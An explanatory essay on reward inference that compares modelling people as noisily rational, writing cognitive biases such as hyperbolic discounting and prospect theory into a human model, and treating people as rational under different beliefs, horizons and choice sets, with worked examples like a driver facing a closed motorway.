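# Modelling people as rational under different assumptions, compared with writing their biases into the model

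## What does it mean to act rationally on different assumptions?

Reward inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what they do. Robots and AI assistants need it because people can rarely write their preferences down in full, while their behaviour constantly gives evidence of those preferences. To infer wants from actions, an AI needs a human model, an account of how a person's wants lead to actions. This is hard to get right because people often act in ways that serve their wants badly. Researchers have two main ways of dealing with this. Some write known psychological biases into the human model. Others suppose that the person chose sensibly, given beliefs or limits that differ from the ones the AI assumed, and try to work out what those beliefs or limits were.

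A driver is on her way home. The motorway normally takes 20 minutes, but an accident has closed it today, and going that way will take her 60. A side road would take 35. She chooses the motorway. The AI in her car has information about the closure. If it assumes that she knows too, the obvious explanation for her accepting an extra 25 minutes is that she likes motorways. If it allows that she hasn't heard, the natural explanation is that she wants to get home and chose the road she thought was quicker. Under the first assumption, the AI may go on choosing motorways for her long after the accident, while under the second it will tell her about the closure.

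### The parts of the inference

A reward function describes what a person wants by giving a number to each outcome or step. Suppose the driver loses one point for each minute of travel and gains θ points for taking the motorway, and the AI has to work out θ. If θ is 0, she only wants to get home quickly, while if θ is 30, she would spend up to an extra half hour travelling for the pleasure of the motorway drive.

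The dynamics are the rules by which actions change the state of the world. In this example, they are where each road leads and how long it takes. The driver acts on her internal model, which is what she believes the state and the dynamics to be. The motorway takes 60 minutes today, but she believes it takes 20.

A planner is the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, treat it as a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. A rational planner returns the policy with the highest expected value, and the standard way to find that policy is to apply the Bellman update over and over:

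V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of being in state s, a is an action, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to state s′, r is the immediate reward, and γ is a discount on the future, which can stay at 1 for a short drive. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of where it leads. Suppose the slip road takes 5 minutes and θ is 0. Turning onto it gives an immediate reward of −5 and puts the driver at the start of the motorway, which is worth −15 if the road is open and −55 if it isn't. The equation therefore gives turning onto the slip road a value of −20 if the motorway is open and −60 if it isn't, compared with −35 for the side road. Only the dynamics differ between the two cases.

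People don't always take the best action, even by their own lights. As Anca Dragan, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, tells the history, economists in the 1940s modelled people as maximising utility, and in the late 1950s Luce and Shepard added noise to the choice. Roboticists took over the noisy version as Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality:

P(a | s) ∝ exp( β · Q(s, a) )

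Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, computed as above, and the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of β times that value. β sets how reliably the person chooses better actions. At β = 0 the driver picks a road at random, and as β grows, her probability of picking the better one approaches 1. Many methods assume a value for β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compares the default of β = 1 with a value fitted to the person's feedback.

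Reward inference works backwards from behaviour to reward. Its main form, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the reward function that best accounts for observed behaviour. For the driver, suppose β is 0.1 and the AI considers two possibilities, θ = 0 and θ = 30, with a prior chance of one in ten that she is the motorway enthusiast. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the AI's inference depends on the internal model it ascribes to her.

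| What the AI assumes about her | Chance of taking the motorway if θ = 0 | Chance if θ = 30 | AI's probability that θ = 30, after watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows of the closure | 8% | 62% | 48% |
| She expects 20 minutes | 82% | 99% | 12% |

The AI that allows for her ignorance has learned almost nothing about her taste in roads, which is about right, since nearly anyone expecting a 20-minute trip would have gone that way. It keeps its initial view that she wants to get home. The other AI's confidence in the wrong answer has risen from 10% to 48% after a single drive. More data of this kind will raise it further, to 88% if the same thing happens on another evening, again with no warning to her.

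### Two ways to explain a choice that looks wrong

An AI that knows of the closure could also put the choice down to noise. Noisy rationality gives a driver who only wants to get home an 8% chance of taking the bad road anyway. That may do for an occasional slip. It does badly with errors that lean in one direction every time, and psychologists and behavioural economists have catalogued a great many of those. Four come up constantly in this field:

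- Hyperbolic discounting is discounting the near future steeply and the far future gently, so that a person who plans to take the larger, later reward gives in when the smaller one comes close.
- Loss aversion is weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size.
- Probability weighting is treating small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller.
- The gambler's fallacy is expecting a run of one outcome to make the other more likely when the events are independent, as with tosses of a fair coin.

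A bias model includes a departure of this sort in the human model as a formula. Chan and colleagues do this by altering one part of the Bellman update at a time. Their optimist, for example, overestimates the chance of good outcomes. As a driver, she might have heard about the accident and trusted that the police would clear it before she got there.

A belief-and-constraint model treats a person as a rational planner but varies their internal model of the world, their available options, and the time and effort they can spend thinking. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) contrasts this approach with models in which errors come from random noise or a known bias. Its examples include a tennis player who hits the ball into the net and a driver who skids on an icy road. Both may have chosen well given a simplified understanding of how balls or tyres behave.

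Whether such people count as rational depends on whether we judge their choices by the real dynamics or by their own model of them. Chan and colleagues call a person irrational if, for at least one reward function, her planner returns a policy with less than the best expected value under the real dynamics. The driver who only wants to get home is irrational by this definition because she lost 25 minutes, although by her own model she saved 15. Some people who seem to disagree about human rationality agree on the facts and are using different standards.

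Limits on thinking further complicate the standard for rational action. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey of the field, find no definition of a rational agent that everybody uses. Perfect rationality means maximising expected utility with every action. Bounded rationality, in Herbert Simon's sense, means taking the first option that is good enough. Bounded optimality means doing at least as well as any other agent could with the same computing resources. The "constraint" half of a belief-and-constraint model usually relies on bounded optimality, which is close to resource rationality, making the best use of limited time, memory and computation. For example, a driver may have heard the traffic report but have only three seconds at the junction to compare two routes. If she then takes the road that is normally faster, she does so for lack of time rather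 than lack of information.

The two kinds of model can overlap. An optimist, for example, can be described either as biased or as rational given her overly rosy beliefs. A bias formula fixes the shape of the error beforehand and often leaves a single number to fit, such as the degree of optimism. A belief-and-constraint model requires finding out what the person believes, which is harder, but it also predicts how she will respond to new information. If the driver is told that the motorway will take 60 minutes, she will take the side road if she simply hadn't known, but stay on the motorway if she loves motorways. If she is an optimist, she may still plan for 30 minutes.

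### Where the idea comes from

Dragan stated the second approach most plainly in the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2020 episode *Anca Dragan*. She says that modelling people as noisily rational works only up to a point, after which one can give up on them as too irrational to understand. Her alternative is to give them the benefit of the doubt and think of them as "actually being relatively rational, but just under different assumptions about the world". When roboticists call a person irrational, they tend to assume that the person has the robot's knowledge of the state of the world, the robot's dynamics and the robot's planning horizon. Without that assumption, some of the apparent irrationality may turn out to be a difference in beliefs. She extends the idea to preferences. Someone choosing a film on Netflix may still be finding out what she likes, so a system that treats each choice as a settled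 preference misinterprets her behaviour.

The person can also know more than the AI. Dragan remarks that people often know a lot of things that robots don't. In the reverse of the motorway case, the driver has heard of an accident that the AI's map doesn't yet show, so she takes the side road. An AI that assumes she shares its map will conclude that she dislikes motorways, even though her internal model was more accurate than its own.

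She admits to doubting herself, because the idea goes against fifty years of behavioural economics, though she suspects it may not contradict where that field is heading. After describing the Lunar Lander experiment, in which she, Reddy and Levine estimated what players of a video game believed about its physics, she calls the evidence "not conclusive in any way". That seems right, because a theory of mistaken beliefs is likely to do well on a game whose physics most players get wrong. Success there is weak evidence that the theory explains loss aversion or the gambler's fallacy, where it is much less clear what false belief the person would have to hold.

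An earlier version appears in Dragan's slides for a 2019 OpenAI symposium talk, *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*. One slide lists four cases in which robots are not rational: when they don't know the dynamics, are still learning, can't plan far enough ahead, or are risk-averse. The next slide lists the same four cases for humans and adds optimism. The comparison has some force, because engineers don't call a robot irrational for having a bad map. Dragan labels the enlarged class of behaviour "broader rationality". However, the list mixes different kinds of things. Not knowing the dynamics is a matter of belief and a short planning horizon is a constraint, but risk aversion looks more like a preference, and optimism is a textbook bias. On the podcast Dragan describes the programme as taking the Bellman update and breaking it "in all sorts of ways"; a year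 later she and her co-authors used the same technique and called the results irrationalities. So whether the behaviour is called rational matters less than which part of the calculation one changes and how one learns the change.

The idea is older than its use in robotics. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as a theory of how people understand one another. They take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the principle that observers expect an agent to choose actions that achieve its desires efficiently, given its beliefs. Inverse planning uses Bayes' rule to infer the agent's goal from its actions. The probability of a goal, given the actions and the environment, is proportional to the probability of those actions given that goal, times the prior probability of the goal. The noise model is the same exponential rule with the same β.

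They tested it with animated dots moving through simple mazes. In one of three experiments, 23 people watched a dot reach a goal, sometimes by a detour, and then predicted its path from a new starting point. When the dot detoured through the same spot from several different starts, people inferred that reaching that spot was also one of its goals. A model that allowed for such subgoals matched their ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.97 at its best-fitting settings. The correlation was −0.03 for a model with a single fixed goal, which could explain a detour only as noise. People evidently look for a reason behind a consistent deviation before they attribute it to carelessness.

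The result has two limits. It concerns how people interpret behaviour, and they could be reading rationality into agents who are quite irrational. The experiments also tested only inferences about goals. In the models, the agent saw its whole environment, so its beliefs always matched the facts. The closed motorway example needs a model in which beliefs depend on what the agent can see. Baker and colleagues sketched one but left it for later work.

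### The driver's error and the AI's error

In the motorway case, the driver may have a mistaken belief about the road, or the AI may have a misspecified human model, meaning one whose assumptions do not fit the real person. Either error can occur without the other. If the driver hasn't heard of the closure and the AI knows this, its model of her is fine even though her belief is wrong. If she has heard and really does love motorways, but the AI assumes that she must be ignorant, the error is in the AI's model, and the AI will keep telling her about a delay she has already accepted.

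Two similar terms refer to different errors. Reddy and colleagues use "internal model misspecification" for a person's mistaken belief, while Dragan (2023), in the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, uses "human model misspecification" for the AI's error in modelling the person. Dragan says that noisy rationality is "completely wrong" as a description of people but can still be useful, and warns that even a small error in the human model can badly distort the reward function that the AI learns. A belief-and-constraint model is meant to account for the person's errors, but the AI can still be wrong about what the person believes, just as it can be wrong about which bias the person has.

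Dragan's 2019 slides suggest, as a rule of thumb, that an AI should be sceptical of its human model if a person looks too suboptimal. The AI estimates β along with the reward function. If no reward function it considers makes the behaviour look sensible, its estimate of β drops, and it should take the low value as a sign that it is missing something and rely less on its model. In the motorway case, this works only if the AI has never considered a taste for motorways, because the driver's choice then looks inexplicably bad and the estimate falls. If θ = 30 is among the candidates, the choice looks perfectly sensible for a driver who knows of the closure, so the estimate doesn't fall and the AI settles on the wrong answer without any sign of trouble.

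## How is a cognitive bias written into a model of a person?

Given two options, a noisily rational model assigns the worse one at most a 50% chance, however low β is, so it can't describe a choice that most people get wrong. A model that includes a bias can describe such a choice, because it first changes the values that the person compares and then adds noise to the choice.

The researcher picks a formula from behavioural economics, substitutes it for part of the Bellman update in the planner, fits its parameters to observed choices, and then uses the altered planner to infer the reward function. Chan and colleagues alter different parts of the update for different biases. To model people's tendency to overestimate their control over random events, they raise every transition probability to a power n and rescale. With n = 2, an action that works 80% of the time looks to the person as if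 it works 94% of the time. To model loss aversion, they leave the probabilities unchanged, compress the rewards and multiply the losses by a constant.

### Hyperbolic discounting

A hyperbolic discounter values a reward r that arrives after a delay D at

value = r / (1 + kD)

where k sets how impatient she is. Take k = 1, with D in days, and offer her either 10 on some date or 15 two days after it.

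| When she chooses | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days before the earlier date | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| Three days before | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| On the day | 10 | 5 |

Ten days ahead, she intends to wait for the 15, but on the day she takes the 10. Exponential discounting, the standard kind, can't produce this change of mind. It multiplies value by the same factor γ for each day of delay, so the 15 is worth 1.5γ² times as much as the 10, whether the dates are near or far. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that exponential discounting is the only kind under which preferences never reverse merely because time passes.

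Fitting k is easy when the rewards are sums of money. Someone who is indifferent between 10 now and 15 in two days has a k of 0.25. It is harder when the AI must infer the rewards as well, since a person who picks a film tonight over a concert on Saturday may be impatient or may just prefer films. A reversal is better evidence because, if nothing else has changed, exponential discounting can't explain it with any pair of fixed rewards.

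The discount curve alone doesn't determine how a person acts over several steps. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit at the step after that is worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before she buys the membership. Once she has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. The plan that looked best at the start is therefore no longer best when it is time to exercise, and a model of her has to specify which of the two valuations she plans by, as well as that she discounts hyperbolically.

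Economists distinguish naive discounters from sophisticated ones. A naive discounter expects her later self to share her present preferences, so she buys a gym membership and then doesn't use it. A sophisticated discounter foresees that she won't exercise, so she doesn't buy one. An AI that assumes exponential discounting will misread both. It can explain the naive discounter's unused membership only as noise or as a sign that she likes owning one, and it may conclude that the sophisticated discounter doesn't care about fitness.

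Small differences in the formula matter too. Chan and colleagues put hyperbolic discounting into the Bellman update by dividing r + V(s′) by 1 + kV(s′). For a single reward D steps away, this gives r / (1 + krD), which looks much like the formula above but never produces a reversal. Its reciprocal is 1/r + kD, so delaying both rewards by ten days adds the same amount to each reciprocal and leaves their order unchanged. With k = 1, this person prefers the 10 at any distance. Two researchers can therefore both say they have modelled hyperbolic discounting and still disagree about whether she will change her mind, which is the behaviour that made the formula attractive.

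Even with the right model, an AI may not be able to learn enough about a person's reward function to identify the best policy for it. Skalse and Abate prove this for non-exponential discounters, however long the AI watches them.

### Temptation and ignorance in one model

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, carried out all four steps and also let the person have mistaken beliefs. In their example, people walk around a small grid of streets looking for lunch. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but it leads past a doughnut shop and she goes in there instead. Her choice is odd whichever she prefers, because if she wanted a doughnut, another branch was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Beth goes to the café by a longer route that avoids the shop.

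Alice is a naive discounter and Beth is a sophisticated one. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10, lunch at the café is worth 15, and the café is two steps beyond the shop. With k = 1 per step, the table above applies. Alice sets off for the café expecting to eat there, but her preference flips to the doughnut three steps from the shop door. Beth has the same preferences but knows in advance that they will flip.

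The model values an action a by

EU(s, a, d) = r(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

where d is the delay, a′ is the action that the person expects to take next and s′ is the state in which she expects to take it. A naive planner predicts a′ by carrying on with the delay at d + 1, as if her later self would weigh things as she does now. A sophisticated planner resets the delay to 0, because that is how her later self will really choose. Both then act with the exponential noise rule.

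To infer preferences, Evans and colleagues gave every unknown a uniform prior and applied Bayes' rule to all of them at once. The unknowns were the value of each restaurant, what the person believed about which restaurants were open, whether she discounted naively, sophisticatedly or not at all, k, and the amount of noise in her choices. If Alice knows the neighbourhood, her walk means that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a doughnut, since she set out for it, but not so much more that she would have resisted the doughnut.

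If Beth's route also leads towards a noodle shop that has closed, she may have taken the detour because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. Her situation would then be the same as the motorway driver's. The model compares this explanation with temptation and noise in a single calculation, so one human model can contain both a bias formula and an uncertain internal model. The two aren't clearly distinct here anyway, since a naive discounter's mistake is a false belief about what she will do later.

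In a last example, the same person eats at the doughnut chain twice and at the café once. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, despite her more frequent visits to the doughnut chain, because it can attribute the doughnuts to temptation and her one long detour to an effort to avoid it. Without time inconsistency, the model infers that she prefers doughnuts and can only treat the detour as noise.

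Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had been to the café before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. They mostly cited mistaken beliefs or a preference for one shop over another, and cited temptation less often. The model's three leading explanations for each walk matched theirs. It ranked temptation lower because temptation fits only if the values of the two restaurants fall within a narrow range. Finally, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% judged that the walker preferred the café.

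That last figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so the true split could be even. It is still informative, because people who only counted visits would have chosen doughnuts. But Alice and Beth are fictional and have no true preferences to recover, so the comparison tests only how people interpret behaviour, as with Baker and colleagues' moving dots. The paper names finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

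### Prospect theory

Hyperbolic discounting covers choices over time. For choices under risk, the usual source is cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992) set out in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. It replaces each outcome by how large a gain or loss it seems, and each probability by how much it counts in the decision. The value function is

v(x) = x^a for a gain, and v(x) = −λ · (−x)^b for a loss

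and the weighting function is

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

with one c for gains and another for losses. Exponents a and b below 1 make each extra dollar matter less than the one before. A λ above 1 is loss aversion. A c below 1 inflates small probabilities and deflates large ones.

The theory is "cumulative" because w applies to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Each outcome's weight is the amount it adds to this weighted chance. In a gamble with a 20% chance of $10, a 20% chance of $5 and otherwise nothing, the $10 outcome gets a weight of w(0.2), about 26%, using the value of c given below for gains. The $5 outcome gets w(0.4) − w(0.2), about 11%. For losses, the calculation starts from the worst outcome.

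Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from 25 graduate students, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, the median λ was 2.25, and the median c was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these numbers, a 5% chance of a gain counts as 13% and a 95% chance as 79%. Similarly, in the raw choices, the median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78, and wanted a possible win of $202 before accepting an even chance of losing $100.

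They put more weight on the pattern of choices than on their own estimates, because fitting a particular curve tests the theory and the curve together. People avoided risk when a gain was likely or a loss unlikely, and took risks when a gain was unlikely or a loss likely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

### Robots that expect people to play safe

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) uses these functions in a robot's model of a person. The model computes the prospect-theory value of each action and then applies the noisy rule to those values. The paper compares this model with ordinary noisy rationality in tasks where the robot already knows the rewards and has to predict what a person will do. This tests the formula and its fit, but not the final step of inferring what the person wants.

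In an online driving study, 30 people imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would cost them $500, while stopping would make them late and bring a different fine. Kwon and colleagues varied the chance that the light would turn red, how much people knew about that chance, and whether they had to answer within eight seconds. Most people stopped in every condition, although stopping was the better choice when the light turned red 95% of the time and the worse one when it turned red 5% of the time. The two models did equally well at 95%, but at 5% only the prospect-theory model could predict that most people would stop.

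The next task was stacking cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time. Of 50 people surveyed online, a large majority chose the stable tower. Ten people then worked with the robot in a laboratory and built the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the noisily rational model, it predicted they would build the unstable tower and often reached for the cup its partner wanted. With the prospect-theory model, the robot got in the way less and moved a shorter distance, and the pair finished faster. Participants also rated that collaboration as more efficient, though their preference for working with that robot fell just short of statistical significance.

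This is good evidence that a robot can be more helpful if it expects caution, but weaker evidence for prospect theory in particular. The unstable tower has an expected value of 21 points, so choosing the stable one gives up only one point on average, and almost any model with a slight dislike of risk would predict that choice. Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters predict the opposite choice. With those parameters, the unstable tower is worth 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, because a 20% chance counts as 26%. Kwon and colleagues got the right prediction by fitting new parameters to their own participants. In the tower study they also scored the models on the same choices used to fit them, which favours the model with more parameters.

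A smaller study in the paper's appendix avoids this problem. Seventeen people each played two maze games, each with a 5% chance that the maze held different rewards from the likely ones. Kwon and colleagues fitted each player's parameters on one game and tested them on the other, where the prospect-theory model again did better. Twelve of the 17 passed up a certain 2 points for a 5% chance of 25. Fifteen chose a safe route worth about 0.9 points over one that offered 1.6 with a 5% chance of losing 10. A person who overweights small probabilities will make both choices, even though the first looks reckless and the second timid. The 1992 medians also predict both choices, although they fail on the towers.

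The case for bias models is mostly that they add few parameters. Hyperbolic discounting adds one number to the human model, and prospect theory adds about five. Behavioural economists have already measured these numbers, so an AI that has seen little of a person can start from their estimates, though the tower results suggest that it shouldn't keep relying on them. An engineer can also read the model's assumptions. A fitted λ of 2.25 is a claim about a person that others can check and dispute, which is rarely true of a weight in a neural network. Kwon and colleagues warn that the extra parameters can still lead to overfitting when data are scarce, and that a robot using their model has to know the rewards and probabilities the person faces.

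### A list without a theory

*We don’t have a hundred biases, we have the wrong model* (2022), an economist's essay in Works in Progress, compares behavioural economics to Earth-centred astronomy. Astronomers kept that model by adding a correction for every planet that deviated from it. Wikipedia's list of cognitive biases now has more than 200 entries, and the essay argues that these are 200 deviations from a wrong model of people. Someone who saves too little for retirement may be loss-averse, overconfident, biased towards the present or afraid of regret. Some of these biases push in opposite directions, so the list contains an explanation for whatever a person does, without a way to predict which bias will apply.

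Experts don't seem to know which bias applies either. The essay describes a trial of 53 ways of getting people to go to the gym, in which the predictions of health experts and behavioural practitioners bore no relation to the results. This is a problem for designers of bias models, who have to start by choosing a formula by judgement. Kwon and colleagues offer a partial guide for choices under risk. When one option was much better than the other, people took it in 93% of trials, so correcting for bias matters mainly when the options are close in value. An AI choosing freely among 200 biases would have no such guide, and could reconcile almost any behaviour with almost any reward function.

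The list also doesn't include how biases combine, though Chan and colleagues note that real people show a mixture of them, including some that nobody has discovered yet. Even for the two formulas in this section, neither theory specifies which to apply first, and the order changes the result. Suppose a person will gain $100 in nine days, with k = 1 and an exponent of 0.88. The gain is worth 7.6 if she discounts the money first and then applies the value function, but 5.8 if she applies the value function first.

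The essay attributes one reply to the economist Richard Thaler, that a patchwork of theories may be the best anyone can do. A stronger reply is that a few of those theories have very strong evidence behind them. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) reran most of the choices from Kahneman and Tversky's original 1979 paper with 4,098 people in 19 countries. When the data were pooled across countries, 94% of the items replicated, as did 12 of the 13 contrasts between items on which the theory rests. The effects were usually smaller than in 1979, and the share that replicated within a single country ranged from 69% to 94%. *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) tested 13,629 people in 61 countries and found five anomalies in choices over time at consistent rates, including the bias towards the present that hyperbolic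 discounting describes.

Both studies replicated patterns of choice across populations, which answers the suspicion that the best-known biases are artefacts of a few American laboratories. A designer predicting a choice between a sure gain and a gamble therefore has good reason to start from prospect theory. But a bias model needs a formula with parameters that fit the person being modelled, and replicating these patterns across populations does not provide one.

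In one of the five anomalies, people often prefer $500 now to $550 in a year, but $5,500 in a year to $5,000 now. In the hyperbolic formula, with D in years, the first choice requires a k above 0.1 and the second a k below 0.1, so no single value fits both. Applying prospect theory's value function first doesn't help, because a power function changes the ratio between the two amounts equally in both pairs. To predict both choices, the designer has to add another correction to the model that makes k fall as the sums grow.

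## Which beliefs and constraints can differ between a person and an AI?

A belief-and-constraint model keeps the Bellman update and changes what the person puts into it. Her version of the update, with a limit on how far ahead she looks, is

V_h(s) = max over a in A of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · V_{h−1}(s′) ]

where h is the number of steps she looks ahead, V_0 is 0, and A is the set of options she considers. Every symbol stands for what the person has in mind. She may be wrong about the state s or the dynamics P, look only a few steps ahead, not yet know her own r, or overlook options that the AI can see. If the AI fills in any of these from its own knowledge, it has to explain the resulting difference in behaviour some other way, and apart from noise, the only thing left to adjust is what she wants.

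### What she believes about the world

The motorway driver knew how fast traffic moves on open and closed motorways, but was wrong about which state the motorway was in. People are often unsure of the state rather than mistaken about it, and then the value of an action is an average over the states they think possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If she puts the chance of a closure at p, she expects the motorway to take 20(1 − p) + 60p minutes, which is less than the side road's 35 as long as p is below 0.375. Her choice of the motorway is therefore consistent with having heard nothing about a closure or having heard a vague rumour of one.

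An error about the dynamics is a wrong belief about what actions do. Suppose a room is at 16 degrees and someone who wants it at 20 sets the thermostat to 28, because she thinks a higher setting makes the heater work harder. But this heater is either on or off, and the setting only determines when it stops. An AI that assumes she knows this will conclude that she wants the room at 28. She read the thermometer correctly, so better information about the state would not help her. Her error will also recur on every cold morning, whereas the driver's lasted one evening.

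With both kinds of difference, the person may also have information the AI lacks. If the thermostat hangs in the sun and reads three degrees too high, a person who knows this will set it to 23 to get 20, and an AI that treats the display as accurate will infer that she wants 23. In the talk *Humans*, Griffiths (2019) gives the fear of sharks as a standard case of people overestimating a rare danger. Peter Galison, a historian of science in the audience, replied that people close to him had recently gone swimming where there had been a shark attack two days before, with seals in the water. The risk there was higher than usual, so an AI with only national statistics would mistake someone who stayed out of the water for unreasonably timid.

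An AI that allows for this possibility can learn about the world from what people do. Suppose its map shows the motorway as open, with a 5% chance that the map is out of date, and the AI assumes that local drivers know whether the motorway is open and only want to get home. With the same noise as before (β = 0.1), a driver takes the side road 18% of the time if the motorway is open and 92% of the time if it is closed. Seeing one driver take the side road raises the AI's probability of a closure from 5% to 21%, and seeing a second, who decided independently, raises it to 57%.

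### How far ahead she looks

Chan and colleagues model short-sightedness in two ways. One stops after h updates, so the person cares equally about everything within h steps and not at all about anything beyond. The other lowers γ, so rewards count for less the later they come. Both can lead to the same choice for different reasons. Suppose one path leads to a reward of 4 in three steps and another to a reward of 10 in eight. A person who looks only six steps ahead takes the 4 because she doesn't consider the 10. A person with γ = 0.8 considers both and still takes the 4, because it is worth 2.0 to her now and the 10 is worth only 1.7.

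The two people choose differently once both rewards are two steps closer. The 10 is now within six steps, so the person with the short horizon goes for it, while the discounter still prefers the 4, whose discounted value is 3.2 against 2.6 for the 10. The difference matters to an assistant because someone who can't see the larger reward would presumably like to hear about it, while someone who discounts heavily may just be impatient, and that impatience could be part of what she wants.

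The AI can also plan less far ahead than the person. A driver who moves into the slow lane two kilometres before her exit gains nothing in the next five seconds. A driving system that plans only five seconds ahead, and assumes she does the same, would have to infer that she likes driving slowly.

### When she is still finding out what she likes

So far the person has known her own reward function. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in learning theory named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses one of several arms. Each arm gives a random reward with its own average, and the player has to find the best arm by trying them. In the assistive version, the person suggests an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and the person experiences the reward. The robot sees her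 suggestions but never the rewards. The paper gives the example of a robot helping someone organise a desk while she is still experimenting with layouts.

If the person already knows what she likes and picks the best arm more often than any other, the robot can pull whichever arm she has suggested most often, and its expected total loss stays finite however long they play. That strategy can fail with someone who is still learning what she likes. Suppose her usual café is worth 0.5 on every visit, and a new one is worth 1 on seven visits out of ten and 0 on the rest. If her first lunch at the new café is bad, she goes back to the usual one. The robot sees her choose it repeatedly and keeps booking it, so she never learns that the new café is better on average. The paper proves that following the majority of her choices can keep the pair on a worse option forever.

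A robot that accounts for the person's learning can do better. If she most often picks the arm with the best average so far, the robot only needs to try every arm occasionally, less often as time goes on, and otherwise follow her most frequent choice. Because the robot does the exploring that she wouldn't do by herself, the pair picks the best arm almost every time in the long run.

The experiments used simulated people, who played 50 rounds with four arms under one of five learning strategies. One strategy picks the arm with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise picks at random. A robot trained for that strategy raised the total reward by 2.1 points, while a robot that assumed the person already knew her preferences lowered it by almost 4. That false assumption made the robot worse than no help under four of the five strategies. Under three of the five, it also made the robot's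 estimate of the arms after five choices worse than if the robot had watched nothing.

The robot's model sometimes has to be right about how a person learns, as well as about the fact that she is learning. The same simulated person lost reward when the robot assumed any of the other four strategies. The best learners also aren't the easiest to help. A person who stays with an arm after a win and switches after a loss does badly alone, because she keeps leaving good arms, but the robot can infer from each choice whether her last reward was good. With help, she lost 3.5 points compared with always playing the best arm, close to the 3.2 lost by the best strategy without help. These strategies come from learning theory, and nobody knows which of them, if any, resembles how real people learn, so the figures show how large the effect can be rather than how large it usually is.

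*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) combines this set-up with a bias model. The person is risk-averse as prospect theory describes, and the robot, which can see the rewards, uses its knowledge of that bias to remove it from the team's choices. This helps her if her caution is a mistake, but if she prefers a safe result, the robot is overriding her.

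### Which options she has

The set A is the easiest part of the update to overlook, because an observer sees what a person chose but not the options she chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop sells an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheaper, dull-looking one with more peanuts. She notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that models her as choosing between the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

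The error arises because, under the noisy choice rule, an option's probability depends on what else is in the set. If the flashy packet is the only option, its probability is 1 whatever she values, so her purchase is no evidence about her tastes. Suppose instead that the robot includes both packets, sets β to 1, and assigns equal probability to her preferring the flashy packet by 2 points and the plain one by 2 points. After one purchase, it will assign an 88% probability to her preferring the flashy one.

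When the person chooses something the robot assumed was impossible, the robot can detect that its assumptions are wrong and fall back on safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues study errors that give no such warning, because the person chooses something the robot assumed was available. They sort these errors into classes by how the person's actual set of options overlaps with the set the robot assumes, and by whether the person could have chosen the best option in either set. They tested each class on 24 randomly generated examples in small simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in her own set, and the robot inferred a reward function from that path and then acted on it. Regret is the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set instead of the right one, so it is negative when the error helped.

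| Class | Options the robot thinks she had | Was the best option open to her? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of hers | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All of hers and some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of hers and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All of hers and some extra | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Some of hers and some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every class because the error usually didn't change what the robot did. In A1 and A2, the person picks the same best option from either set, so swapping her set with the robot's turns one class into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. This makes the two classes exactly symmetric. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if both directions are equally likely. But real designers may not err equally in both directions, and an average over random sets gives little reassurance about any particular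 robot.

B3 is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. In one example, both paths she can take are long and cross a lot of lava, and she picks the one with slightly less. The robot's set leaves out her other path and includes several that are shorter and safer, so it infers that she likes lava and long paths, the opposite of the truth. Such cases are rare, but the largest regret in B3, 24.7, accounts for half of the class's average.

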